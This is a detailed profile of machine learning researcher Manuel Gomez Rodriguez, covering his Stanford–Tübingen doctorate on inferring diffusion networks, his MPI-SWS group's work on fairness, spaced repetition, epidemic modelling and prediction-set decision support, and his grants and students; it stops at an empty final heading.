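# Manuel Gomez Rodriguez: training, career and research group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems

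## Where did he train, who supervised his doctorate, and what did it show?

Manuel Gomez Rodriguez is a Spanish machine learning researcher on the faculty of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), a publicly funded German research institute with sites in Kaiserslautern and Saarbrücken. He studied telecommunications engineering in Madrid and received his doctorate in electrical engineering from Stanford University in 2013, doing part of the work in Tübingen, Germany. His thesis was about diffusion, the way a news story, a product or a disease spreads from one person or website to the next, and how to work out the route when nobody recorded it. His group now works mainly on AI that supports human decisions and on how people respond to algorithms.

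The dates below come from his CV at MPI for Software Systems and from one at TU Darmstadt, written when he was a doctoral student.

| Dates | Post or degree | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001 – July 2006 | Degree in telecommunications engineering | Carlos III University, Madrid |
| July 2006 – June 2007 | Graduate engineer | Analog Devices, Limerick, Ireland |
| Sept 2007 – April 2009 | MS in electrical engineering | Stanford University |
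| June – Sept 2008 | Research intern | MPI for Biological Cybernetics, Tübingen |
| Sept 2009 – June 2013 | PhD in electrical engineering | Stanford University, jointly with Tübingen |
| July 2013 – Oct 2014 | Postdoctoral fellow | MPI for Intelligent Systems, Tübingen |
| From Nov 2014 | Faculty | MPI-SWS |

He held a Spanish government fellowship as an undergraduate from 2004 to 2006. Two Spanish foundations then supported him as a graduate student, Caja Madrid from 2007 to 2009 and Pedro Barrié de la Maza from 2010 to 2013. He turned down two other graduate fellowships.

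### Stanford and Tübingen

Four people signed Gomez Rodriguez's dissertation, *Structure and Dynamics of Diffusion Networks* (2013). Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher at Stanford, signed as primary adviser. In the acknowledgements, Gomez Rodriguez thanks Ng for advice and support, and says that "hopping" between Stanford and Tübingen would have been impossible without Ng's help. He calls Bernhard Schölkopf, who heads the Empirical Inference department in Tübingen, his co-adviser and "truly a Doktorvater" (German for a doctoral supervisor, literally "doctoral father"). Jure Leskovec was first reader and introduced Gomez Rodriguez to research on networks. Emmanuel Candès was second reader. Stanford's library record lists all four as advisers, with Ng as the primary one.

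The eight publications behind the thesis suggest that Schölkopf and Leskovec did most of the scientific supervising. Schölkopf co-authored six of them and Leskovec four, while Ng co-authored none. Timing partly explains Leskovec's role, since he joined the Stanford faculty in September 2009, the month this doctorate began, according to Stanford Data Science's *Jure Leskovec*.

Schölkopf had already supervised the 2008 internship. For his doctorate, Gomez Rodriguez enrolled at Stanford in September 2009 and in Tübingen a month later. Ng and Schölkopf supervised him at Stanford, and Moritz Grosse-Wentrup, Jan Peters and Schölkopf supervised him in Tübingen. Schölkopf's department then belonged to the MPI for Biological Cybernetics. By 2011 the papers list it under the MPI for Intelligent Systems, and that institute's alumni page, *Manuel Gomez Rodriguez*, describes the PhD as joint.

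The Tübingen half of his doctorate began on a different subject. *Manuel Gomez Rodriguez*, a TU Darmstadt profile from those years, presents his doctorate as work on brain-machine interfaces for stroke patients and mentions networks as a sideline. The plan was for a decoder to read a patient's intention to move from brain signals, and for a robot to then move the patient's arm. The idea was that the brain would rewire more readily if intention and movement coincided than if a therapist or a robot moved the arm on its own schedule.

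This work led to two workshop papers in 2010. In one, touch and movement feedback made imagined arm movements easier to decode. The other was about using electrodes under the skull to decode, in real time, the intended arm movements of patients with weakness on one side of the body. That summer he gave talks on stroke rehabilitation at the International BCI Meeting and on information networks at KDD, the leading data mining conference. *A Survey on the Use of Haptic Feedback for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020) lists the rehabilitation work among the stroke studies that used such feedback. His dissertation is entirely about diffusion and includes none of this work.

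### NetInf: working out who copied whom

When a blog mentions a story, the time of the post is public, but the blogger's source usually isn't, because many bloggers don't link to it. Doctors have the same problem tracing infections, as do marketers tracing recommendations. The data they have is called a cascade, a record of when each person or site picked up a piece of information, but not from whom. Formally, it is a list of times, one per site, with infinity for every site that the story did not reach during the observation period. In his thesis, Gomez Rodriguez studied how much of the hidden network can be recovered from many such lists.

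An invented example shows why one list isn't enough. Blogs A, B and C mention the same phrase at hours 0, 1 and 2. Suppose copying delays follow an exponential distribution with rate 1 per hour, so that a delay of t hours has density e^(−t). B can only have copied A. C may have copied B after one hour, with density 0.37, or A after two hours, with density 0.14. The times favour B by a factor of about 2.7. If nothing else separates the two explanations, the probability that C copied B is only about 73%. These factors multiply across phrases, so ten phrases with the same timing would favour a network in which C follows B, over one in which C follows A, by a factor of about 22,000.

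*Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause, 2010) introduced NetInf, an algorithm that applies this reasoning to whole networks. In its model of how stories spread over a given network, a site passes a story along each of its outgoing links with probability β, and the delays on all links follow the same distribution. Each site gets the story from exactly one other site, so the story's route is a tree. If the tree is known, the likelihood of the cascade is the product of the delay density for each link in the tree, β for each of those links, and 1 − β for each link that could have carried the story further but did not. Since nobody saw the tree, the likelihood under the network is the sum of these products over every tree that fits the observed times.

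The number of such trees grows very quickly with the size of the cascade. A theorem about determinants makes each sum manageable, but finding the best network was still impractical, so NetInf keeps only the most likely tree for each cascade. Links run forward in time and cannot form loops, so NetInf can find this tree by choosing the best earlier source for each site independently. To allow for stories that arrive from outside, such as from television, NetInf adds a link with a tiny probability ε between every two sites that have no ordinary link. An unexplained jump then lowers a network's likelihood without reducing it to zero.

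The score of a network is then how much it raises the log-likelihood of all the cascades compared with a network of only weak links. An extra link can never lower this score, so the user has to cap the number of links at some k. Finding the best k links is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact answer for large networks. NetInf instead starts with no links and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most, until it has k links.

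Greedy methods can fail badly, and the proof that this one can't rests on a property called submodularity, or diminishing returns: adding a link to a small network raises the score at least as much as adding the same link to a larger network that contains the small one. In symbols, with F for the score, e for the new link and G inside G′,

F(G ∪ {e}) − F(G) ≥ F(G′ ∪ {e}) − F(G′).

The three blogs illustrate this with β = 0.5 and ε = 0.001. While C has only weak links, adding a link from B to C raises the cascade's score by 6.2, and adding one from A to C instead would raise it by 5.2. Once the link from B is in place, the link from A adds nothing, because C already has a better explanation. George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that, for scores of this kind, the greedy choice reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. In the thesis, NetInf reached at least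 97% of the optimum on a synthetic network and at least 84% on real data.

These percentages describe only the score, and a network can score well but still contain wrong links if the model is inaccurate or the data are thin. This hardly mattered on synthetic networks of 1,024 sites, where the true links were known. Gomez Rodriguez measured accuracy at the point where precision (the share of inferred links that are real) equals recall (the share of real links that the method finds). NetInf's accuracy was in the high nineties on three kinds of network and around 90% on a fourth. A simpler method that scores each link separately reached 40 to 50% under exponential delays and less than 10% under long-tailed ones. NetInf needed about two recorded transmissions per link to reach its accuracy, and about four when cascades were large, because a large cascade gives each site more possible sources.

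The real data were much harder. They came from MemeTracker, a collection of about 170 million blog posts and news articles from September 2008 to August 2009, in which short quoted phrases such as "lipstick on a pig" can be traced from site to site. No true record exists of who copied whom on the Web, so Gomez Rodriguez used hyperlinks as a stand-in. He built a network of 500 sites and 4,000 links, linking two sites wherever a post on one had linked to the other. NetInf reached 44% using the timing of hyperlinks, against 34% for the simpler method, and 28% using the timing of phrases alone, against 17%. Some of the shortfall may come from using hyperlinks as the reference, since a site can copy another without ever linking to it.

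The best-known finding, reported in the journal version (Gomez Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause, 2012), is that the network of the 1,000 largest media sites and blogs has a core-periphery structure. A small core of sites spreads information to the rest, and general news sites connect otherwise separate groups. In the thesis, most links run from news media to blogs. Links from blogs to news media are the rarest and weakest, and blogs take longer to pick up a story, whether from news media or other blogs. In a map of the strongest hyperlink routes, political sites cluster around the Huffington Post, gossip sites around Gawker, and technology sites around Gizmodo and Engadget, while the Washington Post and the Guardian sit between the groups.

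Gomez Rodriguez calls NetInf's accuracy on real data modest and says that the plain hyperlink network gives very similar insights. He was surprised that timestamps were enough to reach them. The agreement between the two sources makes the core-periphery picture more believable, but it's weak evidence that NetInf can find what hyperlinks would miss.

The KDD 2010 paper received an honourable mention for best research paper and had more than 170 citations on Google Scholar by March 2013. MultiTree, a follow-up with Schölkopf, returned to the full sum over trees. It recovered more links than NetInf when there were few cascades (200 for a network of 1,024 sites) and about the same number when there were many.

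### NetRate: a speed for every link

NetInf gives every link the same typical delay. This is wrong for the Web, where professional news sites post within hours and hobby bloggers within days, and it discards useful information. *Uncovering the Temporal Dynamics of Diffusion Networks* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2011), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, introduced NetRate, which infers a separate transmission rate for each pair of sites, with a rate of zero meaning no link.

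The three blogs are enough to show the mechanics. Write a for the rate from A to C and b for the rate from B to C, and leave the delays exponential. The part of the log-likelihood that concerns C is

−2a − b + log(a + b).

The two negative terms account for the time C waited before posting. If A's rate were high, C would probably not have waited two hours. The logarithm favors higher rates, because C did post and must have had a source. The expression is largest at a = 0 and b = 1, so from this one cascade NetRate would infer a link from B with a rate of 1 per hour and no link from A.

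A single story is little evidence for such a firm answer, and a second can change it. Suppose A posts the second story at hour 0 and C at hour 2, while B never posts it. This adds −2a + log a to the expression, and the maximum moves to a = 1/3 and b = 2/3. Both links now exist, and the one from B is twice as fast. If C never posts a story before the observation ends, the expression subtracts, for each site that did post it, that site's rate to C times the hours between its post and the end of the observation.

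Finding all the rates is a convex optimisation problem, so any local optimum is also the global one, and NetRate doesn't need a greedy approximation with a 63% guarantee. Unlike NetInf, it doesn't require the user to choose the number of links in advance, because the negative terms push many rates to exactly zero. The problem also splits into one small problem per site, which many computers can solve in parallel. The paper reports that the method can handle hundreds of thousands of sites. In its experiments, NetRate found more than 95% of the links in synthetic networks and more than 60% in real ones, and it usually beat both NetInf and ConNIe, a rival method from Leskovec's group.

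NetRate makes two assumptions that are doubtful for news, that the network is fixed and that every site after the first got the story from another site in the data. Gomez Rodriguez, Leskovec and colleagues dropped only the first in *Uncovering the structure and temporal dynamics of information propagation* (2014). They let the rates change over time by giving recent cascades more weight, and followed 179 million phrases across 3.3 million sites from March 2011 to February 2012. Among the top 5,000 sites, the routes for perennial topics stayed fairly stable, but for breaking news, clusters of sites formed and dissolved within days. During the Libyan civil war and the Syrian uprising, the number of routes among blogs rose, and blogs moved closer to the centre of the network.

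NetRate is still a standard point of comparison, though no longer the best method. *Inferring Diffusion Structures of Heterogeneous Network Cascade* (2025) compared it with a newer method on simulated networks of 200 nodes in which different kinds of content travel over different links. The newer method estimated the rates with less error, as one would expect, because NetRate assumes that all content travels over the same network.

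### Estimating influence, and the NIPS award

Once the rates are known, they can be used to estimate how many other sites will have a story within a month if a given set of sites posts it now. The thesis did this with InfluMax, a method from a 2012 paper with Schölkopf. When delays are exponentially distributed, InfluMax computes the expected number exactly, but its computing time grows exponentially with the size and density of the network. The comparison in *Scalable Influence Estimation in Continuous-Time Diffusion Networks* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2013) includes InfluMax only for networks of up to 128 nodes.

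This last paper won an outstanding paper award at NIPS 2013, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The award was one of three at the top level, according to a notice from his institute, MPI for Intelligent Systems' *NIPS 2013 outstanding paper award* (2013). His co-authors were Nan Du, who was first author, Le Song and Hongyuan Zha, all at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

Their algorithm, ConTinEst, draws a random delay for every link in the network. With those delays fixed, the time at which a story reaches a site is the length of the shortest path from the source, so ConTinEst needs to count the sites within a distance T. Counting them separately for every possible source would be too slow for a large network, so it uses a method that Edith Cohen published in 1997. It gives every site a random label from an exponential distribution with rate 1. The smallest label among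 n sites then follows an exponential distribution with rate n, so a very small minimum suggests a large neighbourhood. A modified shortest-path search finds these minima for all sources at once. With m rounds of labels, the estimate of the count is m − 1 divided by the sum of the m minima. ConTinEst averages these counts over many draws of the delays to estimate the influence.

Five labels and 10,000 draws brought the error below 1% on a test network of 1,024 nodes. The running time grew about linearly with size, up to a million nodes on 192 processor cores. The same greedy procedure as in NetInf is used to choose the C most influential sources, since influence is submodular too. If every estimate is accurate to within ε, the chosen set reaches at least 63% of the best possible influence, minus 2Cε.

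ConTinEst predicted influence better than competing methods in a test on 10,967 hyperlink cascades among 600 sites from MemeTracker data. The test used rates that NetRate had learned from four fifths of the cascades. The margin was small because most real cascades involve only two to four sites. ConTinEst had a clearer advantage in choosing the sources.

In the reviews NeurIPS published, one referee wrote that the paper "builds heavily" on the 2012 work with Schölkopf and credited it with two clever additions. The reviews also include a concern that the paper gave too little credit to Wei Chen and colleagues, who had used very similar ideas in 2009. The paper does cite Chen's work, and presents its own novelty as reusing the labels for single sources to handle sets of sources, which also provides much of the saving in computation. Schölkopf joined the four authors for a journal article on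 the same problem, *Influence Estimation and Maximization in Continuous-Time Diffusion Networks* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Song and colleagues, 2016).

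## How did he build his group at MPI-SWS, and who has worked in it?

Gomez Rodriguez joined MPI-SWS as tenure-track faculty in November 2014 and became permanent faculty in March 2021. His MPI-SWS CV lists both posts at W2, the middle of three salary grades for professors under the German law on civil servants' pay, so tenure made his job permanent without raising his grade. Under MPI-SWS's current published rules, a first appointment at this grade lasts six years, and the institute can offer a permanent contract after an evaluation in the sixth. He became permanent after six years and four months, which fits that pattern.

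Faculty at this grade choose their own research, lead their own doctoral students and postdocs, and may teach university courses. The institute funds them continuously, so a group doesn't depend entirely on grants. It has 11 faculty and about 45 doctoral students and postdocs. His post did not change in 2026. The notice for his July 2025 lecture, *Improving Decision Making with Machine Learning, Provably*, lists him as "tenured faculty", and in autumn 2026 Gomez Rodriguez still gave the institute's Kaiserslautern office as his address.

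### From networks to human decisions

At first the group continued the subject of his thesis. In an early profile, Gomez Rodriguez described his interest as large real-world networks and what happens on them, especially on the Web and social media. The four workshops he helped organise between 2012 and 2015 were all about networks, and in January 2019 he was still publishing under the name "Networks Learning Group". But in 2018 he had already taught a course at MPI-SWS called *Human-Centered Machine Learning* with Krishna Gummadi, another faculty member. The first half covered fairness and interpretability, and the second half covered methods for understanding and improving human decisions. The group later took the name Human-Centric Machine Learning, its term for machine learning that models how human and algorithmic decisions affect each other.

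The change was less abrupt than the names suggest, because two of the three lines of work below reuse the mathematics of the cascade research, in which events happen at a rate that depends on earlier events. The events were blog posts in NetRate and are study sessions and infections in the later work. The work on fairness, which came first, does not use this mathematics.

**Fairness.** In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016), Zafar, Valera and colleagues studied classifiers whose decisions someone can later check. Anti-discrimination law typically distinguishes disparate treatment, where a decision changes with a person's sex or race when everything else is equal, from disparate impact, where one group gets the bad outcome more often. The paper adds disparate mistreatment, where the classifier makes mistakes at different rates for different groups. In one of its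 examples, police software chooses whom to stop from three men and three women. Two of the men and two of the women are armed. The software stops two men and two women, so there is no disparate impact. However, it makes no mistakes about the men, but it stops the unarmed woman and misses an armed one.

To prevent this, the method adds a constraint to the training of the classifier:

|(1/N) Σ (z − z̄) g| ≤ c.

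Here z is 0 or 1 depending on a person's group, and z̄ is its average over the N people in the data. The term g is zero for anyone the classifier gets right, and minus the person's distance from the decision boundary for anyone it gets wrong. A small c therefore keeps errors from concentrating in one group. The constraint is a proxy for equal error rates, which are much harder to impose directly. It doesn't strictly guarantee them, because a few errors far from the boundary in one group can balance many errors close to it in the other.

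The real-world test used records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, for whom the news organisation ProPublica had checked who reoffended within two years. An ordinary classifier was right 66.8% of the time. It wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of the black offenders who did not reoffend, and for 17% of the white ones. Zafar and colleagues report that their constraint reduced such gaps significantly with a modest loss of accuracy.

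On synthetic data in which one group was harder to classify altogether, equalising false positives could widen the gap in false negatives, and equalising both greatly reduced accuracy. Moritz Hardt and colleagues developed a rival method at the same time, which sets a different threshold for each group. It was about 5% more accurate on the synthetic data, but it uses each person's group to make the decision, which the law may forbid. The paper reporting these results received a best paper honourable mention at WWW 2017, the main academic conference on the Web. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Best Paper Award Honorable Mention at WWW ’17* confirms the award, as does the publication list of MPI-SWS's *(F)airness, (A)ccountability, (T)ransparency and (E)xplainability in Data-driven Decision Systems*, a project page that covers Gummadi's work.

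The group next studied when learners should review material. In a standard model of memory, the probability that a learner still recalls an answer after a time Δ without review is m = e^(−nΔ), where n is the forgetting rate for that learner and question. In *Enhancing human learning via spaced repetition optimization*, Tabibian, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) derived the best review times under models of this kind and found support for them in data from a language-learning platform. But nobody had assigned those learners to a schedule, and critics doubted that learners told to follow one would do as well.

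The research group then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Large-scale randomized experiments reveals that machine learning-based instruction helps people memorize* (Upadhyay, Lancashire and colleagues, 2021). It recruited about 50,700 adults in Germany who were using an app to prepare for the written driving test between December 2019 and July 2020. Learners chose when and how long to study, and the app chose the questions. For one group, the algorithm ranked questions by 1 − m, the estimated chance that the learner had forgotten the answer. A second group got easier questions first, and a third got random ones.

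The comparison matched cases in which learners had reviewed a question equally often over about the same period. The algorithm's group typically forgot about 48% more slowly than the random group and 40% more slowly than the easiest-first group. Under the exponential model, learners who forget 40% more slowly remember for about two thirds longer, close to the headline figure of 69%.

In analyzing the trial, Upadhyay and colleagues left out the 32,445 people who used the app for less than two days, reasoning that no algorithm helps someone who is cramming, and 6,774 who reinstalled the app and landed in a different group. That left 11,481 learners, made up of about 15% of the algorithm's group, 22% of the easiest-first group and 17% of the random group. This weakens the trial, because the algorithm's group had been more likely to quit in the first two days. If the less committed learners were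 the ones who quit, their absence could explain part of the gain. Little of the effect on engagement came from the algorithm, either. Its learners were 51% more likely than the random group to return within four to seven days, but easiest-first learners were 48% more likely.

**Epidemics.** During the pandemic, the group returned to studying diffusion, this time of a virus. *Quantifying the Effects of Contact Tracing, Testing, and Containment Measures* (Lorch, Kremer and colleagues, 2020) simulates Bern with 133,790 inhabitants and 2,174 real places such as schools, bars, bus stops and supermarkets. Simulated people visit places near their homes, and their risk of infection at each place rises with the number of infectious people who are there or have just left. With only two fitted numbers, the transmission rates at these places and in households, the model reproduced the city's case counts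 from March to May 2020. It also produced superspreading, in which most infected people infect few others and a few infect many, although the researchers had not built this in.

In the simulation, confining each half of the population on alternating days reduced peak hospital admissions, and the number of people each infected person infected during exponential growth, about as much as halving everyone's visits. Confining only people over 60 did not reduce peak hospital admissions significantly. Contact tracing by smartphone helped, but even if 75% of people used the app, the average infected person infected fewer than one other only if everyone also cut their activity by at least 25%. The model assumes perfect tests, results within 30 minutes and enough capacity for everyone the policy selects. These assumptions favor contact tracing, so the finding that it was not enough on its own is more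 credible. However, the movements were synthetic, and results varied a lot between runs.

In 2021, Gomez Rodriguez, Lorch and two members of his group, Stratis Tsirtsis and Abir De, published a related paper in *PLoS Computational Biology* on pooled testing, in which a laboratory tests several people's samples together to save tests. It covered how to pool the contacts of an infected person when superspreading is common. Another paper, in 2022, was about using Bluetooth beacons to manage epidemic risk. Gomez Rodriguez and several dozen others also co-wrote a review of disease surveillance and modelling, which *Nature Medicine* published in May 2026.

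### Two European grants

The European Research Council has supported the group through a Starting Grant awarded to Gomez Rodriguez in 2020 and a Consolidator Grant in 2024.

| | HumanML | Counterfact |
|---|---|---|
| Type of ERC grant | Starting Grant | Consolidator Grant |
| Awarded | 2020 | 2024 |
| Sum | €1.49 million over five years | About €2 million over five years |
| Proposals in the round | Over 3,300 | Over 2,300 |
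| Success rate, all fields | Under 14% | Under 15% |
| Awards in computer science | 20 | 16 |

HumanML started from the criticism that designers build machine learning systems to make decisions alone, using passively collected data, even though human and algorithmic decisions influence each other in practice. According to the summary in Saarland Informatics Campus' *Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez awarded ERC Starting Grant*, the project would develop algorithms that account for this feedback and can work at different levels of automation. The algorithms would also account for people changing their behaviour to get a better decision, and show people what they could do about a bad one. The planned applications included content moderation, credit scoring, medical diagnosis and autonomous driving.

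The European Commission's CORDIS record of *Human-Centric Machine Learning* lists 33 publications, a few of which Gomez Rodriguez did not co-author. Eight have some form of the word "counterfactual" in the title, so work on the subject of his second grant began under the first. In 2023 he also helped organise an ICML workshop called "Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines", a year before he won the grant with the same title.

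People learn from counterfactuals, or thoughts about what would have happened had something been done differently, and the premise of the second project is that algorithms traditionally could not. According to MPI-SWS's *Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez awarded ERC Consolidator Grant*, the planned system would work out how a person would have decided with different advice, and use this to choose what advice to give. It would also go through a person's past decisions and point out alternatives that would have led to better outcomes. The project promises decision support that "can only increase and never decrease" the average quality of human decisions. This is ambitious, but a system could improve the average while making some individual decisions worse. The group also plans large experiments with laypeople and experts. The project was due to start as soon as HumanML ended, in 2025.

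### Students and postdocs

Four of his doctoral students finished in 2025 and 2026, and all of them stayed in research. The table also shows two former postdocs.

| Name | Role in the group | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Stratis Tsirtsis | Doctoral student, defended August 2025 | Postdoc, Hasso Plattner Institute |
| Nina Corvelo Benz | Doctoral student, PhD 2025 | Postdoc, MPI of Biochemistry |
| Nastaran Okati | Doctoral student, PhD 2026 | Group leader, MPI for Intelligent Systems |
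| Eleni Straitouri | Doctoral student, PhD 2026 | Tenure-track faculty, IMDEA Software |
| Isabel Valera | Postdoc, 2015 | Professor, Saarland University |
| Abir De | Postdoc | Tenure-track assistant professor, IIT Bombay |

Gomez Rodriguez announced the four students' moves himself. The announcement about Okati is dated May 2025, but it appears between two items from spring 2026, so the year is probably an error.

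Tsirtsis has worked on the widest range of topics of the four, starting with the Bern simulation and pooled testing, then moving to counterfactuals and how people respond strategically to algorithms. He has continued to publish with the group since leaving, and is presenting a tutorial on the economics of generative AI at NeurIPS 2026 with Ander Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez. Corvelo Benz began in June 2021, and ELLIS lists her subject as human-centric machine learning in healthcare (*Nina Corvelo Benz*). Straitouri worked on systems that narrow down the options a person chooses from. In March 2026, while still a student, she presented this research at IMDEA Software (*Designing Systems to Improve Humans, Reliably*), which hired her that autumn. Artola Velasco, a current doctoral student, works mainly on the pricing and economics of language models.

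Valera first worked with him before he had a group, as an intern at MPI-SWS in 2013, when he was still a postdoc in Tübingen and supervised her with Gummadi. She returned as his postdoc in 2015 and then held a Humboldt fellowship at the institute until 2017. The fairness paper dates from those years. She later held posts in Cambridge and at MPI for Intelligent Systems, and now leads Saarland University's *Machine Learning group* and is adjunct faculty at MPI-SWS. De worked on how to divide decisions between people and algorithms. He then moved to Mumbai, as Saarland Informatics Campus reported in *Abir De accepts faculty position at IIT Bombay*. Suhas Thejaswi, a more recent postdoc, has co-authored papers on decision support, the ranking of language models and refugee resettlement. Upadhyay, who led the driving-test trial, also belonged to the group, according to the Max Planck Society's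 *Researcher Portfolio*.

Not all of his co-authors trained with him. The Bern simulation had seven authors, of whom only he and Tsirtsis were at MPI-SWS. Lorch, its first author, was an outside collaborator, and Schölkopf was Gomez Rodriguez's former co-adviser and by then a long-standing co-author. Interns are harder to identify because they are not marked in publication lists. They typically stay for 12 to 14 weeks, and MPI-SWS says that successful internships often lead to joint papers. Other collaborators come from outside computer science or from other institutes. They include the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg, with whom he has studied how people assign responsibility when a human and an AI act together, and Nuria Oliver of ELLIS Alicante in Spain.

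### Professional service

He has been a Fellow of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, since 2019. In 2023 he was programme co-chair of ECML-PKDD, Europe's main conference on machine learning and data mining, and joined its steering committee. He co-chaired a track at FAccT, the leading conference on fairness and accountability in algorithms, in 2020 and has been on its steering committee since 2021. He was also a workshop co-chair for ICML in 2022 and for NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025, helping to choose the smaller meetings that run alongside the main programme.

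Much of the rest is reviewing. He has been an action editor at the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* since 2021 and at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* since 2024, handling papers' reviews and recommending decisions. He has also reviewed proposals for the ERC, which funds his own group, and for national research funders in Germany, Switzerland, Israel and several other countries.

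## What has the group found about AI that supports human decisions?

Gomez Rodriguez thinks researchers should design and judge AI as support for people because, in most real settings, "algorithmic and human decisions feed on and influence each other". He said this in *AI just needs a little of that human touch*, an article on the European Commission's CORDIS site about HumanML, his first ERC project. He described the project's models as "an additional head" that helps people reach better decisions than a person or an algorithm could alone. He also argued that judging AI this way reduces the harm it could do to the public. A web search found no public statement by him on catastrophic AI risk or regulation. The closest is a footnote in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) on the EU's AI Act mentioning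 "harm" more than 35 times.

The group aims for complementarity, where a person using an AI system does better than either the person or the system alone. In much of its work towards this goal, the AI narrows down the options and the person makes the final choice.

### Prediction sets

When an AI system offers a single answer, its user must decide each time whether to trust it. The system is more accurate on some cases than on others, so a doctor who follows it when it is wrong and overrules it when it is right may do worse than with no system. Designers often add an explanation, a confidence level or a track record to help users decide. In a 2023 talk, Gomez Rodriguez said the evidence on whether these additions help is mixed.

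The group's alternative is a prediction set, a short list of possible answers from which the user must choose. For a blurry photo of a vehicle, the set might be "truck", "car" and "pick-up". The user no longer has to judge when to trust the system, but can be right only if the set contains the correct answer.

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed building the sets with conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes them contain the truth at a chosen rate. Suppose the designers choose 95% and have 120 labelled photos that they kept out of the classifier's training. For each photo they compute a score,

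s = 1 − (the classifier's confidence in the true label),

which is high when the classifier was badly wrong. They then sort the scores and take the 115th smallest as the cut-off, because 95% of 121 is 114.95, which rounds up to 115. If the cut-off is 0.9, the set for a new photo consists of every label in which the classifier has at least 10% confidence.

This works because the new photo's score is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking of all 121, provided the photo comes from the same source as the other 120. The chance that its score is no higher than the cut-off is therefore at least 115/121, or just over 95%, and in that case the set contains the true label. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, but a poor one produces longer sets.

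The 95% is an average, so the rate can be lower for hard photos. The actual rate also depends on which 120 photos the designers used. The group therefore relies on a stricter guarantee, in which enough labelled photos keep the actual rate close to the chosen one with high probability. Neither guarantee holds if the system is later used on a different kind of photo.

A higher rate also means longer sets, which make the user's choice harder, so designers need to find the rate at which people do best. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues looked for it using a mathematical model of how experts choose, and tested the result only in simulations. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) learned the best rate from people's actual answers instead of from such a model.

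With 120 labelled photos there are only 120 different cut-offs to compare, but testing each one separately would still take many answers. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez avoid most of these by assuming counterfactual monotonicity, which means that someone who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. Each answer then also shows what would have happened with at least half of the cut-offs not yet covered, so about seven answers can replace 120.

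No experiment can test this assumption directly, because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different set. But it implies that people are more accurate on average with smaller sets that contain the correct answer, and the group's experiment confirmed this for all but the easiest photos. The method also tolerates some violations of the assumption. When the researchers scrambled the data so that every photo violated it, the method's cut-off gave an accuracy only 3.8% below the best possible.

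### Forced choice against optional use

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 2,751 people online for this experiment, which they presented at ICML in 2024. The participants gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 distorted photos, each showing one of 16 kinds of thing, such as a bear, an oven or a bicycle. People on their own were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

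In one version of the system, people could choose only from the prediction set. The other version added an "Other" option, which let them pick any label outside the set. People were more accurate with the first version at every competitive setting. This is surprising, because the second version let them pick the right answer even when the set left it out.

Some people did answer correctly by choosing a label outside the set. But at every setting, this happened less often than a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. Those wrong answers seem to include labels chosen from within the set, which forcing people to choose from the set would not have prevented. The direct comparison of accuracy is therefore better evidence than this explanation of it.

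Some experts may object to losing options, but Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez point out that pilots already fly with automated systems that stop them from taking certain actions.

### Counterfactual harm

Forcing experts to choose from a prediction set can make them get cases wrong that they would have got right alone. In an invented example, an expert working alone is right in 70% of cases. The prediction sets contain the right answer in 95% of cases, and the expert picks it in 85% of those. Accuracy rises to 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%. But the expert cannot be right in the other 5% of cases. If the expert would have got 70% of those right alone, the system causes errors in 3.5% of all cases.

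Out of 1,000 cases, the expert gets 35 wrong that they would have got right without the sets. If monotonicity holds, they also get about 143 right that they would otherwise have got wrong. The harm depends on which cases the sets get wrong. If the expert also finds those cases hard and would have got only 40% of them right alone, the harm falls from 3.5% to 2%.

Straitouri and colleagues call it counterfactual harm when a person who would have been right alone is wrong with the system. Nobody can observe this directly, because a person cannot make the same decision for the first time both with and without the system's set of answers. Under the monotonicity assumption, however, harm occurs exactly when the person is right alone and the set leaves out the right answer. Designers can therefore estimate it from unaided answers before anyone uses the system. An earlier definition by Jonathan Richens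 and colleagues starts from decisions people have already made with the system, so applying it would risk causing the harm being measured.

The group's method lets the designer cap the average harm at a level α. It collects n unaided answers and counts the number k that a given cut-off would have turned from right to wrong. The cut-off is acceptable if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next case is harmful. With 199 answers and a cap of 5%, a cut-off may harm at most nine answers. If it harms more, the designer has to use longer sets. The sets in the example cause 3.5% harm, so they would probably meet a 5% cap but not a 1% cap.

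Because the monotonicity assumption can't be tested, Straitouri and colleagues also offer a version that assumes only that people are, on average, at least as accurate with smaller sets that contain the right answer. An experiment can check this weaker assumption, but the version based on it gives only a range for the harm. The upper end of the range is the lower end plus every case in which the expert was wrong alone and the set contained the right answer. In the example, those cases are 30% of 95%, or 28.5%, so the harm could be anywhere from 3.5% to 32%. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the range is often wide, and advise caution about using the stronger assumption where the stakes are high.

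They tested the method on the same kind of distorted photos with five classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from 69% to 85%. The cut-offs it selected usually kept harm within the cap, though it often rejected others that would also have been safe. Every system that narrowed the options did some harm, and a 1% cap ruled out the most accurate systems, so designers have to trade accuracy against harm. The method also treats all mistakes as equally bad and limits only the average harm, so one group of patients could still be harmed more than another.

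### The wildfire game

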